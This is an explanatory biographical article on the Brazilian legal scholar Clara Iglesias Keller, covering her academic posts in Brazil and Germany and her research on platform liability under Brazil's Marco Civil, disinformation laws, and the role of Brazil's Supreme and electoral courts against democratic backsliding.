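# Clara Iglesias Keller: Career and Work on the Regulation of Platforms and AI

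## Legal training in Brazil and London, and research posts in Germany

Clara Iglesias Keller is a Brazilian legal scholar in Berlin who studies digital platforms, disinformation and the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on democracy. Disinformation is false information spread to cause economic, political or reputational harm. She leads a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society. Much of her writing is about platform regulation, the rules that states impose on companies such as social networks, search engines and messaging services.

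Throughout this work, Keller examines who may legitimately make rules for digital technology and what follows when courts make them. Parliaments pass statutes, agencies issue regulations under them, and companies set terms for their own users. A judge who settles a single dispute may also end up making a rule that binds everyone else. These bodies differ in who appoints them, how openly they work and who can overrule them, so a rule's claim to obedience may be stronger or weaker depending on which body made it. Brazil is her main case because its courts have taken an unusually large part in governing platforms.

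### Training and legal work in Brazil

Iglesias Keller studied public law, which governs the state's powers and its dealings with citizens, at the Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ). She completed a master's degree there in 2011 and a doctorate in 2019. In 2012 she took an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in information technology, media and communications law at the London School of Economics and Political Science. These dates come from *Clara Iglesias Keller*, a profile by her former employer, the Hans-Bredow-Institut. Her doctoral thesis examined under what conditions regulating digital platforms is legitimate, and she published a book on the subject in Portuguese, also in 2019. According to her current profile, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Clara Iglesias Keller*, her doctoral grade was equivalent to "summa cum laude", the highest for a German doctorate.

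She also worked in Brazil as a visiting lecturer, teaching constitutional law at UERJ and the regulation of technology at the Rio de Janeiro branch of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research institution. At UERJ she took cases without pay for the Human Rights Clinic and was executive editor of the law journal *Publicum*.

At FGV she was a senior researcher on "Supremo em Números" ("Supreme Court in Numbers"). The project's researchers analyzed Brazilian court decisions as data, using computers to process legal records, and combined this with theoretical work on the case law. Legal scholars more often read a few leading judgments closely, but with a large set of records they can also study questions such as how often a court takes up a certain kind of case or how long it leaves one pending.

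Outside the university, she sat on the advisory board of ANCINE, the federal agency that regulates Brazil's film and audiovisual industry, and worked as legal counsel for media groups and law firms. She had seen regulation from both the agency's side and the companies' side before she took up research posts in Germany. These Brazilian jobs have no published dates, but all of them had ended by early 2020, since HIIG's *Clara Iglesias Keller, Dr*, a profile from her first months in Hamburg, describes them in the past tense.

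### Posts in Hamburg and Berlin

Iglesias Keller has held posts at four German institutes, often two at a time. Several of the institutes' web pages are years old and still list former posts as current, so her profiles appear to contradict one another.

Her earliest connection in Germany was with the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, which studies digitalisation across several disciplines. She gave a lunch talk there on data protection and regulation in Brazil on 31 October 2018, before she had finished her doctorate. She was an associated researcher in a research area on "the developing digital society", although one version of her HIIG page describes her as a "fellow". She kept this association for some years alongside her other jobs. The bookseller Abbey's still gives it as current in an author note for *Constitutionalising Social Media* (2022),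 which she edited with Edoardo Celeste and Amélie Heldt, but HIIG now lists her as a former associate.

Her first full research post was in Hamburg, at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut, which studies media and public communication. She arrived in October 2019 on a fellowship that was to end in April 2020, with a project on how states try to regulate disinformation. The stay grew much longer than that: the Hans-Bredow-Institut gives her time there as a postdoctoral researcher as October 2019 to the end of 2022. During those years she became coordinator of its Digital Disinformation Hub. She held that position by 2021, according to the author note in Keller's *Don't Shoot the Message*, an article on disinformation law in that year's July to September issue of the Brazilian journal *Revista Direito Público*. (She has published under both Keller and Iglesias Keller.)

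The same note lists her as a senior researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, a social science institute outside the university system. The Hamburg and Berlin jobs therefore overlapped, and an old author page, the Internet Policy Review's *Clara Iglesias Keller*, also lists both. At the WZB she joined the group "Politics of Digitalization". Later descriptions call her a postdoctoral researcher there, but they seem to refer to the same job.

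The fourth institute is the Weizenbaum Institute, also in Berlin. It dates from 2017, when a consortium of seven institutions won a federal competition to set up a German internet institute. The Wissenschaftsrat (2024), the council that advises German governments on science policy, lists the members as four Berlin universities, the University of Potsdam, a Fraunhofer institute for communication systems and the WZB. Each member can host the institute's research groups.

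Iglesias Keller can therefore belong to both. Her Weizenbaum group, "Technology, Power, and Domination", is based at the WZB, according to an organisation chart from the Weizenbaum Institute (2025). Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist and the founding director of HIIG, heads the WZB group and is principal investigator of the Weizenbaum one, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Jeanette Hofmann*. re:publica's *Marielle-Sophie Düh*, a speaker's biography for a Berlin digital conference, describes the two groups as jointly organised. The Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Clara Iglesias Keller*, a member page with a 2025 copyright line, lists her as both a postdoctoral researcher in the WZB group and leader of the Weizenbaum group.

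Iglesias Keller probably led the group from the outset. It began on 15 September 2022, when the political scientist Lena Ulbricht moved over from leading its predecessor, "Quantification and Social Regulation", according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Dr. Lena Ulbricht*. Ulbricht's CV lists her as leading the new group with Iglesias Keller from September 2022 to September 2023. If Iglesias Keller did lead it from the start, she did so for some months while still employed in Hamburg.

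Ulbricht then took an interim professorship in Munich, and has held a chair at the University of Hildesheim since October 2024. The Weizenbaum Institute still described her as co-leader for a time after she left for Munich, so it is unclear exactly when the joint leadership ended. The organisation chart of 25 November 2025 lists only Hofmann and Iglesias Keller as heads of the group. Iglesias Keller's position appears unchanged in 2026, as the institute still presented her as the group's leader in July.

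### The group "Technology, Power, and Domination"

The Weizenbaum Institute had 16 research groups in 2025, four in each of four research areas, according to its annual report (*Jahresbericht 2025*). Iglesias Keller's group belongs to the area on digital infrastructures in democracy. The institute still depends on fixed-term funding. Its second phase began in 2022 with about €50 million from the federal research ministry, of which Ulbricht and Hofmann secured €900,000. Its board is now preparing a research programme from 2028 and the structures for a permanent institute.

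The group studies how digital infrastructures change power and domination in society. Political theorists generally call it domination when some people are subject to a power they cannot effectively check. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Technology, Power, and Domination* sets out the group's programme, which has two objects.

The first is the platform as a way of organising society. A platform company typically sets the terms on which other people trade, talk or find work, and its position comes from being the intermediary between them. As more of social life passes through these companies, their internal arrangements begin to shape markets, public communication and personal relations. The programme's word for this spread is "platformization".

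The group's other subject is AI, which it studies as an automated way of producing knowledge and making decisions, in settings that range from steering everyday behaviour to public administration. For example, if a benefits office used a model to rank applications, the ranking would be treated as knowledge about the applicants and would also largely determine the decision.

The question of who makes the rules raises different difficulties for social networks and for AI used by public authorities. With a social network, the state tries to bind a private company from outside. When a public authority adopts AI, the state is both regulator and user, and has an interest in how strict the rules are. The group studies both state and private domination and asks how they relate. It also looks for remedies, asking how democratic institutions can contain the new forms of power and what strategies are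 open to those who want to design digital infrastructure differently. Its members examine proposals from civil society as well as legislation.

They come from sociology, political science, law and computer science, and compare countries. In September 2023, for example, Ulbricht, Iglesias Keller and Danny Rayman gave a conference paper in Prague on coronavirus apps in Latin America, Asia and the European Union. Hofmann and Ulbricht are political scientists, so Iglesias Keller brought legal expertise to the leadership.

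On 20 and 21 November 2025 the group held a workshop in Berlin on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Iglesias Keller organised it with Sebastian Berg, Jana Heim, Florian Irgmaier and Ann-Kathrin Koster. The call for papers, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Generative AI & The Faces of Power* (2025), explains that the title alludes to the political theorist Steven Lukes. Lukes argued in the 1970s that power has more than one face: winning an open conflict, keeping an issue off the agenda, and shaping what other people want.

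The organisers saw a similar variety in research on generative AI. Some scholars write about economic concentration, others about authority over knowledge or the continuation of colonial relations, and each line of work has its own vocabulary. The organisers thought nobody had systematically worked out where these ideas of power complement one another and where they conflict, and they intended the workshop to begin that comparison.

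The workshop's final programme, from the Weizenbaum Institute, had fourteen papers in four panels, and Iglesias Keller gave the opening and closing remarks. Paola Lopez of the University of Bremen spoke on the power of large language models to define what is true. Mariana Valente, of the University of St. Gallen and the Brazilian research centre InternetLab, spoke on control over creative work. Other papers dealt with health care, schools and AI-generated images of the body. Rainer Mühlhoff of the University of Osnabrück gave the public keynote on what the institute's announcement, *The Power of AI* (2025), calls a dangerous alliance between technology ideologies and right-wing politics. None of the fourteen titles mentions law or regulation. The workshop belonged to the theoretical half of the group's work, in which it examines what kind of power is at issue before anyone proposes a rule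 for it.

From March to September 2026 the group took part in a project closer to practical regulation, the Data Center Observatory. Iglesias Keller led it with André Ullrich and David Rejeski, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Alissa Steer*, the page of a student assistant on the project. The institute's project description, *The Data Center Observatory*, counts almost 12,000 data centres worldwide, which house the computers that run platforms and AI systems. They use about 4 percent of Germany's electricity, a share that could reach 10 percent by 2037, and already use more than 20 percent of Ireland's. Many communities use whatever legal tools they have to stop or slow construction, but they do so piecemeal and learn little from each other. The project aimed to collect knowledge about rules that work, build a research network and prepare an application for longer funding. It extends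 the question of rule-making from online speech to land, water and power supply, where a town council may have more say than a national parliament.

### Networks, teaching and journals

Iglesias Keller is a founding member of the executive committee of the Platform Governance Research Network, an international association of scholars. Platform governance includes both the regulation of platforms and how companies govern their own users, especially through content moderation (decisions to remove, restrict, label or rank what people post).

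Robert Gorwa, a political scientist at the WZB, also co-founded the network, according to his website. He and Iglesias Keller organised its first annual conference, held online from 24 to 26 March 2021, with João Carlos Magalhães, Amélie Heldt and Christian Katzenbach. The hosts were HIIG and the Hamburg institute, and she held positions at both at the time. Magalhães later became an associate researcher in her Weizenbaum group. In June 2025 Iglesias Keller posted on social media to welcome the conference's return and share the call for a free online edition on 1 and 2 December that year. She is also a member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, whose scholars study how constitutional ideas such as fundamental rights and limits on power apply to digital technology.

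She has kept ties to Brazil as a visiting professor at the Instituto Brasileiro de Ensino, Desenvolvimento e Pesquisa (IDP), a private higher education institution that also publishes *Revista Direito Público*, where her disinformation article appeared. She is also on the international editorial board of *Revista da AJURIS*, the law journal of a judges' association in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. In Germany, she is an editor of the *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*, which the Weizenbaum Institute launched in 2021.

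### Brazil's Supreme Court and electoral court

Two Brazilian courts figure throughout Iglesias Keller's work. The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), the Supreme Court, decides whether laws comply with the 1988 constitution and tries criminal cases against senior politicians. It has eleven justices, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE) is the highest electoral court, and she has advised it through an expert committee. The TSE runs elections, writes detailed rules for them and judges disputes under those rules, whereas in many countries a commission runs elections and the courts step in only when someone complains. Three of the TSE's seven judges are sitting STF justices, and one of them is always its president.

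## Who should make the rules for online platforms

In her doctoral thesis, which Lumen Juris of Rio de Janeiro published as *Regulação nacional de serviços na Internet* (2019), Iglesias Keller asks how a national government should regulate internet services such as social networks and ride-hailing apps. Her answer depends on the two ideas in her subtitle, exception and legitimacy.

"Exception" refers to the belief that the internet is too different from earlier technologies for ordinary law to govern it. Many engineers and scholars held this view in the 1990s. John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments in 1996, and the lawyers David Johnson and David Post argued that a network without borders needed rules separate from territorial law. In the thesis, Keller rejects their conclusion but keeps part of the premise. She draws on the American legal scholar Tim Wu, who asked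 what the internet was supposed to be an exception to. The internet is not an exception to law, because the people behind it can still be jailed. But as a means of communication, it differed from the telephone, radio and television, above all in its openness and lack of a central operator. Keller takes this difference as a reason to design rules specifically for the internet, not to leave it without rules.

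For Keller, a legitimate rule must have democratic participation behind it and must also work. A rule passed by an elected parliament can therefore fall short of legitimacy because it fails to achieve its purpose. This definition conflates the right to make a rule with the quality of the rule, and Keller does not use it consistently. In her conclusion, she divides failed internet policies into the ineffective and the illegitimate, as if these were separate faults.

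### What a state has to justify

In the thesis, Keller breaks legitimacy into questions about why a state regulates, who does the regulating and how. In a capitalist democracy, free enterprise is the default, so the state needs a reason to interfere. The usual reasons are market failures, such as monopoly, and the protection of fundamental rights or social values. Keller adds the promotion of innovation, which she argues a regulator of internet services should treat as an aim in its own right.

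The state can regulate platforms directly, companies can regulate themselves, or the two can divide the work through co-regulation, with a public body supervising the companies' part. Keller looks for alternatives to "command and control", meaning detailed orders backed by penalties. A state can instead set broad principles, apply competition law, encourage non-binding codes or act through the technical design of a service.

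She applied this scheme to Brazil's 2018 data protection law and to Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on internet rights and duties. In both cases she found that lawmakers had understood innovation only as legal certainty for entrepreneurs and had experimented little with new institutions or methods.

*Exception and Harmonization* (Keller, 2020), a HIIG discussion paper, presents some of the theory in English. "Harmonisation" means extending existing law to a new service, for example by putting ride-hailing apps under the taxi rules. Keller thought governments dealt with each industry's disputes separately, and so swung between harmonisation and exceptional treatment, which often meant doing nothing. She proposed three wider debates as a common basis. *Entre exceção e harmonização* (Keller, 2019), a Portuguese article on the same theme, calls them instrumental, regulatory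 and exceptionalist.

The instrumental debate is about whether the state's traditional tools are still enough when companies, technical bodies and international organisations also make rules. The regulatory debate is about the difficulties that new technologies cause any regulator, such as how to act early on a risk without stifling the invention. The third debate is about the internet's special character, and here Keller gives most weight to Lawrence Lessig, the American lawyer who argued that software code works as a kind of law because it fixes in advance what users can do. If Lessig is right, companies were regulating the internet before any parliament tried to, and a state that stays out leaves their rules in force.

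In her thesis, Keller considers three possible justifications for private rule-making on such a scale: digital constitutionalism, corporate social responsibility, and decision-making shared among governments, companies and civil society. She is fairly sceptical of all three, describing them as rhetorical resources for justifying a global structure of power, though they may help to steer it towards the public interest. Most declarations of internet principles are not binding, but she counts the Marco Civil as an exception because Brazil wrote such principles into a statute.

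### How Article 19 worked

Before the Marco Civil, Brazil had no statute on intermediary liability (an online service's legal responsibility for what its users post), so judges improvised. In the best-known case, the television presenter Daniella Cicarelli and her boyfriend sued over an intimate video of them on YouTube, and a court had the whole site blocked for almost 48 hours. An early draft of the Marco Civil provided for notice and takedown, under which a platform becomes liable if it ignores a complaint. According to Monteiro's *The Last Breaths of Brazil’s Marco Civil?*, the drafters replaced this with a court-order rule during the second round of public consultation.

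Suppose a social network user falsely claims that a named baker in Rio steals from her staff. The baker can complain to the platform, which may delete the post under its own terms of use or leave it up. Under Article 19, the platform owed her no damages for leaving it up, even if it knew the claim was probably false.

Her next step was to go to court, where she had to identify the post clearly and specifically. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law, took this to mean giving the post's web address. If the judge found the post unlawful and ordered its removal, the platform had to take it down by the deadline, within the technical limits of its service. The platform became liable for damages only if it failed to do so, however long the post had been up before the order. Whoever wrote the post was still responsible for it under ordinary law.

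The Marco Civil made two exceptions. For intimate images shared without consent, a platform became liable if it did not act diligently after a notice from the victim. The law left copyright to separate legislation, which was never enacted. Monteiro writes that courts tended towards notice and takedown in copyright cases too.

The rule was meant to protect speech. A platform that risks damages each time it keeps a disputed post has good reason to delete anything controversial, including lawful criticism. Carlos Affonso Souza, who co-supervised Keller's thesis, was among the scholars who praised the rule's design. But Keller's *Policy by judicialization* cites a study by Fábio Carvalho Leite of claims against Facebook at the Rio de Janeiro Court of Appeal, which found that judges awarded compensation in 65 percent of the cases examined, despite the exemption.

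### Policy made one lawsuit at a time

*Policy by judicialization* appeared as a conference paper in 2019 and as a journal article in 2020. Judicialisation is the shift of policy decisions from legislatures and agencies to courts. Keller accepts that Article 19 was constitutional, and that judges are better placed than companies or administrative authorities to decide what free expression protects. But she objects to making lawsuits the only public check on platforms.

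Keller starts from the fact that a liability rule affects far more than the parties to a case. Platforms consider the risk of damages when they write their internal policies, so a ruling about one post can change how they treat millions of others. To judge whether courts are suited to this role, Keller draws on Brazilian debates about health care. Patients there sue for drugs that the public system does not supply, and judges grant them case by case, which affects a budget that judges do not manage. The legal scholar Jane Reis Gonçalves had grouped the criticisms of such litigation under legitimacy, institutional capacity and selectivity in order to answer them. Keller applies the same categories to platforms.

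She finds the complaint about legitimacy the weakest. Although voters do not choose judges, it is a court's job to protect individual rights, including free expression, even against a majority. But she adds that free expression can also require the state to act, for example by securing a diverse media system, and that such measures belong primarily to the legislature and the executive.

Keller is more troubled by the courts' capacity to make rules. A lawsuit is designed to give a judge the facts of a single dispute. The parties can call experts, but nobody is responsible for working out how the decision will affect other users or smaller platforms. The STJ had nonetheless drawn general rules from 98 of its decisions, including that platforms need not screen posts in advance but must have a minimally effective way of identifying their users. Keller regards some of these rules as ordinary interpretation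 and some as policy, and admits that the line is blurred. Even a procedural rule, such as the requirement to supply a web address, determines how much work falls on the victim when copies of a post spread. She would expect a body with technical expertise to decide such questions, whether or not she agreed with the result.

Her main example of judicial error is the YouTube block, which was drastic and did not stop the video from spreading. The block is good evidence that judges can misunderstand the internet, but it came before the Marco Civil, so it is little evidence of how they performed under Article 19. She also does not compare the judges' record with that of a regulator or a parliament.

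Selectivity is the strongest part of the case, because judges decide only the disputes that someone brings. If the baker cannot afford to sue, no public authority examines what the platform did with her complaint. People with money can have a court review the platform's conduct and perhaps award compensation, but in a country as unequal as Brazil, many people cannot. The platform's own rules settle everyone else's disputes, including those of users whose lawful posts it deletes. Keller concludes that a system which looked like state regulation was in practice close to self-regulation, with little transparency about the disputes that never reached a judge.

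This is also why Keller denies in the thesis that Article 19 was co-regulation. The law did not divide tasks between the state and companies, set up supervision or require disclosure. She contrasts it with Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which made large platforms handle complaints about certain criminal content and report on the results. She thought NetzDG was a step in the right direction, although its scope was narrow because it did not cover removals under a platform's own terms, which account for most removals. She was more hesitant about creating a new content regulator, as Britain was then proposing, because a badly designed one might push platforms to delete even more. She thought better controls on the existing arrangements were more promising.

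### A warning in 2019 and a ruling in 2025

In December 2019 the STF was about to decide whether Article 19 was constitutional. In *Online content regulation in Brazil faces risk of setback*, an article on HIIG's website, Keller (2019) argued that striking it down could make matters worse. Brazil had no structural supervision like Germany's, and no procedure that platforms had to follow before removing content, like Canada's for copyright complaints. Article 19 provided the only public scrutiny. Without it, she expected a return to scattered case law and expected platforms to delete too much for fear of damages.

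The two positions are consistent. She thought the system was inadequate because courts were the only public check, and for the same reason she didn't want to remove that check before building another. She wanted an addition to Article 19.

The STF postponed its decision and finally ruled on 26 June 2025. The case concerned a woman who found a fake Facebook profile in her name that insulted her friends. Facebook did not remove it when she reported it, and an appeal court awarded her damages after holding Article 19 unconstitutional. The STF held the article partly unconstitutional and wrote a new set of liability rules. Massaro and Reis (2025), in *From Shield to Scrutiny*, set them out for InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre:

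| Kind of content or service | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general | If it fails to act after a notice |
| Crimes against honour, such as defamation | If it disobeys a court order |
| Copies of a post a court has already ruled unlawful | If it fails to act after a notice, even in honour cases |
| Email, closed video or voice meetings, private messaging | If it disobeys a court order |
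| Paid or promoted posts, and networks of bots | Presumed liable without notice, unless it proves it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Serious crimes on a large scale, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse material | If its preventive or corrective measures fail systemically |

The baker would therefore still have to sue over the original post, but if she won, she could have identical copies removed by notifying the platform. Platforms must also give users due process, publish annual transparency reports and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

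Barata (2025), in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability*, describes a different scheme, in which a notice is enough for violations of honour, probably because he works from the vote of one justice, Luiz Fux. Massaro and Reis follow the rules the Court adopted, so their account is safer to rely on for this point.

According to Barata, Fux's vote defended the ruling by arguing that platforms moderate content to please advertisers, that lawsuits are too slow to prevent irreparable harm, and that only the threat of liability would make companies act. Fux also relied on the doctrine that the state must protect fundamental rights against private parties as well as refrain from violating them.

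Massaro and Reis partly welcome the outcome. The rapporteur, Justice Dias Toffoli, had proposed strict liability, which requires no fault, for a wide range of content, and they think this would have been devastating for free speech. They also value the exception for honour crimes, because people who sue journalists to intimidate them mostly rely on such claims. But they find "unlawful acts" so broad that a platform may delete lawful debate about drugs or abortion to be safe. "Systemic failure" has no defined threshold, so one judge might find it in ten posts and another only in hundreds. The same principles also apply to a small blog or a volunteer-run encyclopedia as to the largest companies. Barata worries most that private companies must now judge whether a post glorifies a coup, where political speech can be hard to distinguish from crime. He would have preferred duties about how platforms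 moderate content, overseen by an independent regulator.

Keller's 2019 warning was partly correct. She feared invalidation without a replacement, but the Court supplied one, and its transparency and due process duties fill some of the gaps she had pointed out. Her fear of legal uncertainty looks better founded, since thousands of judges must now interpret terms the Court left vague. Both commentaries share her concern about excessive deletion, but they base it on incentives and give no figures on what platforms have removed since the ruling.

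Her larger argument applies more strongly to the ruling than to Article 19. Congress had chosen the court-order rule in 2014 after years of public consultation. In 2025, after Congress had shelved its own bill, a court used a dispute over one fake profile to set general duties for platforms. It relied on the state's duty to protect rights, an area Keller had assigned primarily to the elected branches. The justices seem to have recognized the problem, since they urged Congress to legislate. The government announced a bill but had published no draft by early November 2025.

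### Blocking a whole service

Courts can also order a platform blocked entirely. In 2019, Iglesias Keller counted court-ordered website blocks among the measures that had proved ineffective because they ignored how people and companies behave online. Her institute profile lists technology bans among her recent work.

On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) blocked X (formerly Twitter) after the company refused to remove accounts accused of spreading misinformation and left itself without a legal representative in the country. The ban affected about 40 million users and lasted 39 days. In *The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans*, Ventura, Barrie and colleagues (2026) followed 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December 2024. They estimated each user's political leaning from the news sites the user shared, then compared how activity changed among right-leaning and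 left-leaning users, adjusting for each user's normal activity and for daily changes across the platform.

Posting fell sharply but did not stop. During the ban, right-leaning users were 5.8 times more active relative to left-leaning ones. Ventura and colleagues explain this partly as political signalling, in which leaving X showed respect for the Court and getting round the block showed loyalty to its opponents. Three months after the ban ended, X was still more conservative than before, and 9 percent of the users never came back. The sample was not random, so the figures describe people who were already sharing political news, not Brazilian users in general.

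A lasting political sorting of users is the kind of side effect Keller thought courts were poorly equipped to foresee. Her criticism that blocking is ineffective applies less well to X. The YouTube block failed to stop the video it targeted, but the block on X was meant to make the company obey, and it did.

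## Disinformation and the role of Brazil's courts

Keller's early criticism of rule-making by judges dealt mostly with disputes between platforms and private individuals. Disinformation was a harder case because, from 2019 to 2022, Brazil's president was a leading source of it, the courts were among his targets, and Congress failed to agree on a law. Keller first asked what a democratic state may do about false information, and later studied what Brazil's judges had done.

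### Regulating content, data or structure

In her 2021 article *Don't Shoot the Message*, Keller adopts a broad definition of disinformation from the media scholar Alice Marwick and colleagues. It covers falsehoods spread for profit, for a political or ideological goal, or to cause harm. Intent separates disinformation from misinformation, which people pass on by mistake. Keller considers a law against misinformation even harder to justify than one against disinformation, because it would punish people for being wrong.

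She examines laws that parliaments had passed or were debating and sorts them by what they try to control. Some target content, meaning the message itself. Ethiopia introduced prison sentences for spreading disinformation in 2020. Belarus allowed a ministry to block social media without a court's approval. In France, a judge can order platforms to stop the spread of false information before an election.

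Keller considers some of these laws worse than others. Prison threatens liberty more than a rule that encourages platforms to delete too much, and an official's order is more dangerous than a judge's. But every such law requires someone to decide what is true, and then imposes that person's version of the facts. Hate speech and terrorist content are illegal because they seriously threaten other people's rights, whereas disinformation often does not, and the term can cover parody or a quotation taken out of context.

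Keller also expects content laws to achieve little, because punishing one person for sharing a false story doesn't change the advertising and recommendation systems that spread it. She follows the communication scholars Andreas Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder, who see disinformation as a symptom of wider changes in public communication. Her case for regulation doesn't depend on the disputed claim that disinformation swings elections. Even if it changes no votes, disinformation can do harm by weakening trust in institutions and the norms that restrain people in power.

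A second group of laws controls personal data. They mainly address microtargeting, which means sending political messages to small groups selected using that data. A campaign can send a false claim only to the voters most likely to believe it, and its opponents may never see the claim to answer it. Data protection law can limit what data campaigns collect, share and use. Such limits also carry some risk for speech, because parties may lose a legitimate way of reaching voters, and if a rule covers only "political" uses, the enforcer has to decide what is political.

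The remaining group, laws on structure, changes how platforms operate. These laws may require reports on content moderation, disclosure of who paid for an advertisement, or a fair procedure for users whose posts a platform removes. Such a law is more dangerous if it also requires removals, because platforms may again delete too much. Keller also cites Natali Helberger, who warns that these laws may confirm platforms' role as governors of online speech.

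Keller concludes that statutes should target data and structure. Her argument is stronger on free speech than on effectiveness. She admits that evidence on how well these laws work was still missing, so her claim that they are more promising rests on a theory of how disinformation spreads. Her categories also overlap, since Germany's NetzDG combined transparency duties with removal duties. She leaves disputes over facts to journalists, fact-checkers and public debate but allows courts to establish the truth afterwards in individual cases, a role that Brazil's courts went far beyond.

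### What states have tried

Three years later she took part in a wider survey for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In *Staatliche Maßnahmen gegen Desinformation*, Iglesias Keller, Freihse and Berger (2024) examined 66 measures from 17 countries, all adopted or updated since 2016, and grouped them by aim. The measures included funding, voluntary agreements and new agencies as well as statutes. The group names below come from the English edition, *State actions against disinformation*.

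| Aim | Example | Main risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating false information | Criminal penalties, fact-checking, media literacy | Penalties silence lawful speech; fact-checking is slow and costly |
| Governing digital intermediaries | The EU's Digital Services Act | Removal duties give platforms more power over debate |
| Promoting transparency and quality in government communications | Moldova's official Telegram channel on the war in Ukraine | Information turns into propaganda |
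| Strengthening media pluralism and professional journalism | Australia's code to make technology companies pay for news | The code may favour established publishers |
| Building up public institutions | France's agency against foreign digital interference | Security bodies intrude on privacy and speech |

The survey's main finding is that no single measure is enough, and that a narrow focus on false content carries the greatest risk for citizens' rights. Democracies as well as authoritarian states punish disinformation. Taiwan, for example, made it an offence to spread it on behalf of hostile foreign forces. Support for journalism, which restricts nobody's speech, was much less common than fact-checking or rules for platforms. Because the survey is a catalogue, it shows which measures states choose but gives little evidence about which ones work.

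Iglesias Keller and colleagues use Brazil as an example of the risk posed by governments themselves. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Jair Bolsonaro's government withheld data and delayed reports on infections and deaths, and in June 2020 news organisations jointly published their own figures. They also note that Brazil has special rules on speech during elections, and that rules made for such a sensitive period may become the norm in everyday life.

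Most of their recommendations assume a government that wants to reduce disinformation and a parliament able to legislate. Brazil had neither under Bolsonaro. A bill on platforms had been before Congress since 2020 and remained stuck after he left office.

### How the Supreme Court acted

The courts filled that gap. *Facing disinformation in democratic backsliding*, a 2024 article by Iglesias Keller and Diego Werneck Arguelhes, a law professor at Insper in São Paulo, explains how the courts were able to do so. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by those who hold state power. The article is a case study of Brazil from 2018 to 2022. Bolsonaro, who became president in 2019, sought the impeachment of an STF justice, supported a plan to enlarge the court and repeatedly claimed that elections were open to fraud.

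The authors argue that the response depended not only on judicial independence but also on the wide powers of the STF and the TSE, and on the three justices who sit on both courts. The justice who presides over the TSE has great influence over its agenda and can issue urgent orders alone. The same few justices could therefore treat a false claim as a crime in one court and as an electoral offence in the other.

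Bolsonaro and the STF first clashed directly during the pandemic, when he disputed the evidence on vaccines and opposed most social distancing. The STF held unanimously that local governments could impose their own restrictions. Bolsonaro's position was unpopular, and the court gained public support. According to the paper, this support was decisive for the court's later confrontations with him.

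By then the STF already had its most important tool, the Fake News Inquiry. Its chief justice had opened the inquiry in March 2019 so that the court could investigate online attacks on its own justices and honour. Starting an investigation was traditionally outside the court's role. The chief justice relied on a previously unused internal rule about offences committed on the STF's premises, and stretched it to cover threats made anywhere online.

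Justice Alexandre de Moraes presided over the inquiry, which from 2020 led to further investigations into politicians, business people, soldiers, ordinary Bolsonaro voters and digital platforms. He and his colleagues no longer had to wait for a trial and could order posts removed or accounts blocked while a disinformation campaign was still under way.

In March 2022 Moraes ordered a block on the messaging app Telegram throughout Brazil because the company had ignored earlier orders to remove several channels. The block, like the later one on X, was meant to force compliance, and Moraes lifted it once Telegram complied. That August he became president of the TSE, in time for the election in which Bolsonaro was seeking a second term.

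### How the electoral court acted

Some of the TSE's measures were mild, such as media literacy campaigns, published corrections and agreements under which platforms labelled posts about the election or gave the court a direct channel for reporting content.

Resolution 23,714/2022, which the TSE adopted ten days before the vote, went much further. It allowed the court to act against disinformation about the election's integrity without waiting for a complaint. The court could order platforms to immediately suspend "knowingly false" or badly decontextualised claims, and to suspend accounts that spread them repeatedly. The TSE's president alone could extend a removal order to identical posts and suspend access to a platform that kept disobeying.

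Critics across the political spectrum objected to the resolution. Experts told the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* that the court had changed the rules just before the vote and given itself more power. The legal scholar Eneida Desiree Salgado, whom Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes cite for her criticism of the overlap between the courts, published an article that year calling the judiciary a "(pretty) bad political regulator". The STF upheld the resolution, which Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes find hardly surprising given how close the two courts are. The ruling is the clearest example of the problem with this overlap, since three of the TSE's judges also sit on the STF, which is supposed to check it.

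The TSE also made new law by reinterpreting existing rules. Brazilian electoral law punishes the abuse of communication media, a category that had generally meant broadcasters and the press. In October 2021 the TSE ruled on a 2018 campaign of microtargeted WhatsApp messages supporting Bolsonaro. It found no violation in that case, but held that disinformation sent through messaging apps could count as such an abuse and be grounds for removing a politician from office. The same month it removed Fernando Francischini, a legislator in the state of Paraná, for spreading disinformation about the electronic voting system during the 2018 election.

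These precedents were a warning to Bolsonaro. In July 2022 he summoned dozens of foreign diplomats and told them the voting system was unreliable and electoral judges were working to help his opponent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The TSE ordered Facebook, Instagram and YouTube to remove videos of the speech, and a centre-left party, the PDT, sued him for abusing his office. On 30 June 2023, months after his defeat, the TSE ruled against him 5 to 2 and barred him from elected office for eight years.

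### What the courts gained and lost

Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes conclude that judges were a key reason backsliding did not end Brazilian democracy. Many people shared false claims to show which side they were on, whether or not they believed them, so corrections had little effect. Someone had to be able to penalize the politicians responsible. Iglesias Keller and Arguelhes draw on *How Latin America's Judges Are Defending Democracy*, a 2024 article in which the legal scholar Diego Zambrano and colleagues defend the judges on similar grounds.

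A single case study cannot show how much the courts contributed to the outcome. Congress also did not support Bolsonaro's measures against the courts, and neither the army nor the air force backed his plan to stay in power after losing the election. The paper mentions both facts and claims only that the courts were one cause among several.

They are equally concerned that powers a few judges can use quickly against an authoritarian president would be just as useful to judges who sympathise with one. Newly appointed justices could therefore use the same powers for the opposite purpose without any change in the law.

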